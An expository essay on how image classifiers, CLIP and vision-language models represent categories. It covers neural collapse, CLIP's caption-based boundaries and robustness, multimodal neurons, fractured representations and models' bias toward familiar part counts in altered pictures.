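Because a collapsed network spaces its class averages equally, the average leopard is as far from the average jaguar as it is from the average remote control. Measured from the centre, the angle between any two averages has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. With a thousand classes, that is almost exactly a right angle. This arrangement is ideal for keeping classes apart, but it doesn't encode that leopards and jaguars are both cats. Differences within a class disappear too, so a typical leopard and a very odd one end up at the same point, whereas people who compare animals with a prototype can say which of the two is the better example.

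Real networks only approach this limit, so *neural collapse* is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of it appear even before a network labels all its training images correctly. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it often occurs on the training images but not on new ones. The features of new leopard images remain spread out, even when most are nearest to the leopard average.

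The benefits are also disputed. Papyan and colleagues found that training past the point of zero errors improved accuracy on test images in 18 of 21 comparisons, with a median gain of about a third of a percentage point. Fooling the networks also took larger changes, as measured by DeepFool. But two of the three networks trained on ImageNet became less accurate. Hui and colleagues describe experiments in which more collapse went with features that were less useful for a new task. This would be expected if collapse discards differences within classes, because a network that maps every animal to one point can't use that point to tell a cat from a dog. Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse mainly concerns how networks fit their training data. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse an often beneficial alignment.

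Hui and colleagues also point out that two networks can have identical decision boundaries even though only one has collapsed. One can even add layers to any trained network so that its last layer records only the label it assigns to each image, without changing any of those labels. So neither a tidy arrangement of averages nor the boundary can show whether a network has kept what the members of a class have in common.

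One way to test for this is to ask which of three pictures is the odd one out. Most people shown a leopard, a lion and a sofa would pick the sofa. A network can answer by finding the two pictures with the most similar features and choosing the third, but in a fully collapsed network all three pairs are equally similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate people's judgements of similarity, then adjusted large pretrained networks to match it. They report that the adjusted networks agreed better with people, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as animals against furniture, and generalised better to other tasks.

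This work shows that a network's features can represent the relations between categories without making it a worse classifier. It doesn't show that training on labels alone produces those relations, because people's judgements supplied some of the information missing from the labels.

### Boundaries drawn from captions

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, each turn their input into a vector of length 1. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million pictures with text from the internet. Each training step used thousands of pictures and their captions, and adjusted the networks to bring each picture's vector closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions.

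To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a leopard". If z is the list for the image and tᵢ the list for the text of class i, CLIP chooses the class with the largest tᵢ · z. Because both lists have length 1,

‖z − tᵢ‖² = 2 − 2 tᵢ · z

and the largest product belongs to the nearest text. The boundary between two classes is

(tᵢ − tⱼ) · z = 0

This is a flat surface again, halfway between two prototypes, but the prototypes come from language. Nobody has to supply labelled photographs of leopards.

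Suppose, for example, that the lists record only a cat's body, spots and upholstery, in that order. Before scaling, the text for "lion" is (1, 0, 0), "leopard" is (1, 1, 0) and "sofa" is (0, 0, 1), while a picture of a leopard-print sofa is (0, 1, 1). After scaling, the picture's similarity to "lion" is 0, to "leopard" 0.5 and to "sofa" 0.71. If "lion" and "leopard" are the only labels, CLIP labels the sofa a leopard, as the two-cat classifier does. If "sofa" is also a label, CLIP chooses it without any new training.

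The boundary between "leopard" and "lion" depends on the difference between their text vectors, (−0.29, 0.71, 0). A cat's body counts slightly against "leopard" here because the vector for "lion" contains only that feature. The difference between "leopard" and "sofa" is (0.71, 0.71, −1), so there a cat's body counts strongly in favour of "leopard". A network can therefore represent what lions and leopards share and still separate them with a boundary that makes little use of it.

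CLIP's training is discriminative, since the model only has to tell an image's correct caption from the wrong ones, but the captions are far more varied than a list of a thousand classes. When one caption mentions a leopard on a sofa and another a leopard-print sofa, the model can't match them to their images by spots alone. The experiments with invented bugs suggested that learners have more reason to learn what is typical of each category when they have to make more distinctions, and CLIP's training requires more distinctions than any fixed set of labels.

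### What explains CLIP's accuracy in new settings

OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both labelled 76.2 percent of the ImageNet test images correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP got 60.2 percent right and the ResNet 25.2 percent. The largest gap, 77.1 against 2.7 percent, was on a set of photographs chosen because a similar ResNet got them wrong, so that comparison favours CLIP. On new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, CLIP led by only about six percentage points.

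*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted test sets. The paper suggests this may be because a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. But CLIP also differs from the ResNet it was compared with in other ways, including its use of language and the amount and variety of its training images.

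*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separates the effect of captions from that of the training pictures by using ImageNet photographs that still had captions. The researchers trained some models on these pictures and their captions, using CLIP's method, and others as ordinary classifiers on the pictures alone. On most of the shifted test sets, models of the two kinds did equally well when their ImageNet accuracy was the same, and neither kind came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from captions was therefore not enough to produce CLIP's improvement. The comparison doesn't show which property of OpenAI's pictures was responsible, though, and captions make it practical to use so many pictures.

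*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes how a CLIP model loses part of its advantage on pictures from shifted distributions when researchers continue to train it on ImageNet labels, though a significant part remains. Ordinary training on labels seems to make the model rely more on patterns specific to ImageNet, even when it starts with better features.

There are two reasons to be careful about the original result. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check how many of the test pictures CLIP had already seen, as the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out. The advantage may also be limited to certain kinds of change in the pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP was more accurate on naturally shifted pictures, but that it was generally no more robust than standard models on the paper's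 other tests.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different forms, which they reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One neuron responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". These inputs share almost no texture or outline, so a detector for a local pattern could not respond to all of them.

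This is better evidence than anything from the texture experiments that a network can meet Freiesleben's first condition, which requires part of the network to become active when instances of a concept appear. The same neurons helped explain a new kind of error. When Goh and his colleagues stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with more than 99 percent probability, even though the apple was still plainly visible.

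The recogniser that called the leopard-print sofa a jaguar seems to have relied on too superficial a feature. CLIP failed differently, because its features were so general that they hardly distinguished an object from its name. This often helped CLIP match pictures with captions in training, since a caption is likely to repeat a word visible in the picture, but it is the wrong way to decide what an object is. People also connect the word "iPod" with the device, but they know that writing the word on an apple doesn't make the apple an iPod.

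### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and two colleagues, 2025) examines how whole networks are organised, rather than individual neurons that respond to a subject. Jeff Clune had earlier complained that classifiers only learn to draw lines between clusters. The paper compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

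The first network, which produces a picture of a skull, came from the picture-breeding website Picbreeder. For the second, the researchers kept the same layers, replaced the weights with random ones and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical. To compare the networks' internal activity, the researchers displayed each neuron's activity across the picture as a separate image.

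In the network from Picbreeder, the left and right halves matched from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the halves did not match until the output, and the earlier layers contained an irregular patchwork. Varying a single weight in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while varying one in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no recognisable meaning.

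Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. A simple case shows what fracture means. Both of these formulas give the absolute value of x when all the constants are 1:

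y = k · (relu(x) + relu(−x))

y = a · relu(x) + b · relu(−x)

Suppose that further training on only positive values of x changes the slope there to 1.2. In the first formula, k changes, so the left side changes too. In the second, only a changes, so the function is no longer symmetric. No test of the original outputs could have distinguished the two formulas. The first is better only if the two sides should change together.

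The skull comparison has serious limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. The networks are tiny, each learned one picture, and neither is a classifier. Picbreeder's users also kept choosing pictures over many generations, which favoured networks that produced other appealing pictures when slightly changed. Training by gradient descent did not reward this, so the networks differ in the goal they were optimised for as well as the method. An earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite suggests that the goal matters. When an evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, its networks were also much more bloated than the originals.

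They did test one obvious objection, that the trained network might look disorganised only because they were inspecting individual neurons instead of combinations of them. The contrast remained when they viewed the features in other ways and when they changed many weights at once. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two networks that draw a butterfly. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents replaced the human users, and the skull they evolved also changed more smoothly than one trained directly. Human taste may therefore not be essential, although the agents still chose pictures by their appearance.

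Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, show that gradient descent does not always produce a patchwork. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave its adjustable weights new random values and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its neurons showed left-right symmetry, though the network was less well organised than the original. They got a similar result from a densely connected network by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and retraining the rest, which reduced 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard methods of removing the same number of weights did not produce this result, and neither did networks with too few or too many layers.

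Their measure of organisation is the share of weights that can be altered slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture as, say, a skull. This is crude, because it counts a weight that has no effect on the picture the same as one that opens the skull's mouth.

Better organisation may help a network keep what it has learned when it has to learn something else. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on a variation of what they had learned, using only some of the possible inputs, then trained them back to the original, and repeated this many times. On the inputs left out, the well-organised networks kept their original behaviour much better than the others. The advantage disappeared when a variation was too large or did not fit the regularity the network had stored. Both researchers helped propose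 the original hypothesis, and their tests again used simple functions and single pictures.

For large models, the evidence is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it answered correctly each time. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine each time. They infer that it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but they acknowledge that it may have unified its procedures or may have learned more separate cases. If a fractured network can produce both right and wrong answers, answers alone can't show whether a network is fractured.

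### A dog with five legs

Vision-language models accept a picture and a question and write an answer, so they might seem to escape the critique of classifiers. They are generative models, but what they generate is text:

p(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, image, question)

where wᵢ is the i-th word or piece of a word. The image is on the right-hand side of the bar throughout. The formula gives no probability for the image itself, and so no direct way to recognise that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. When the answer is a single word, such a model acts as a classifier with a very long list of labels, and there is a boundary between the pictures for which it answers "four" and those for which it answers "five".

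Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested that boundary with altered pictures of familiar things. One member of the group, Anh Nguyen, had led the 2014 search for fooling images. The group used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked models how many legs each animal had. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered correctly 2.12 percent of the time on average. The same models had identified and counted everything correctly in a set of unaltered pictures.

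The models also failed on logos with an extra stripe, chessboards with a missing piece and other altered objects. Across all seven kinds of picture, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Accuracy rose to 38 percent when the researchers removed the background.

These models rely so heavily on dogs having four legs that they overlook the fifth leg. Cats and horses also have four legs, so the number doesn't help to tell the three animals apart. This mistake is nearly the opposite of the one that critics saw in early classifiers, which they said learned what distinguishes a leopard from a lion but not what the two have in common.

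Bayes' rule shows how a model could answer "four" even if it detects the extra leg. Suppose its training implies odds of 10,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than five, and that what it extracts from the picture is 100 times more likely if there are five. The combined odds still favor four by 100 to 1, so the model would give an answer that is sensible for dogs in general but wrong for this picture. Some evidence suggests that models extract more from the picture than their answers reflect. Vo and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of the image-processing part of such models, and it counted legs with 95 percent accuracy.

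### Newer models and altered pictures

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers models released since then. It uses 554 pairs of pictures in which one picture is normal and the other has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. The 16 models tested had to choose the right number from four options. They averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent.

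Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right. Two smaller models with publicly available weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6 and 62.1 percent. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, so these results are not the best the models can do.

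The rise from 2 percent in the first test to about 50 percent in the second does not measure progress, because the second test uses different objects and changes. It also offers four options, so guessing alone would get about a quarter right. The comparison with people somewhat favors the people, because each human answer is the majority choice of 25 of them. But they saw each picture for only a few seconds, so the task was clearly easy for them.

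In about 77 percent of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the normal number of parts, far more often than one would expect if they were just counting badly. They gave the normal number about two-thirds of the time when a picture showed fewer parts than normal, compared with 22 to 36 percent of the time when it showed more. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture and not just from its name.

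Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to make the models use the picture more. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the altered pictures.

| Change | Models tested | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Allow step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 |

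The last of these changes adds no information and only alters how much weight a model gives to different areas of the picture. The gain therefore suggests that some of the evidence was present but underused, much as the bird features were in Waterbirds. However, the gain is small and comes from the best of twelve settings tried for each model. Most of the failures remained after every change, so it is unclear how much of the evidence the models had represented.

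Training on the task itself has a larger but narrower effect. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Before training, the models counted legs almost perfectly when the picture did not contradict what is normal for the animal, but they got none of the altered animals from the 2025 test right. After training, they got between 22 and 35 percent right. Their gains were smaller and less consistent on altered logos (such as the stripes on a shoe), flags and other objects.
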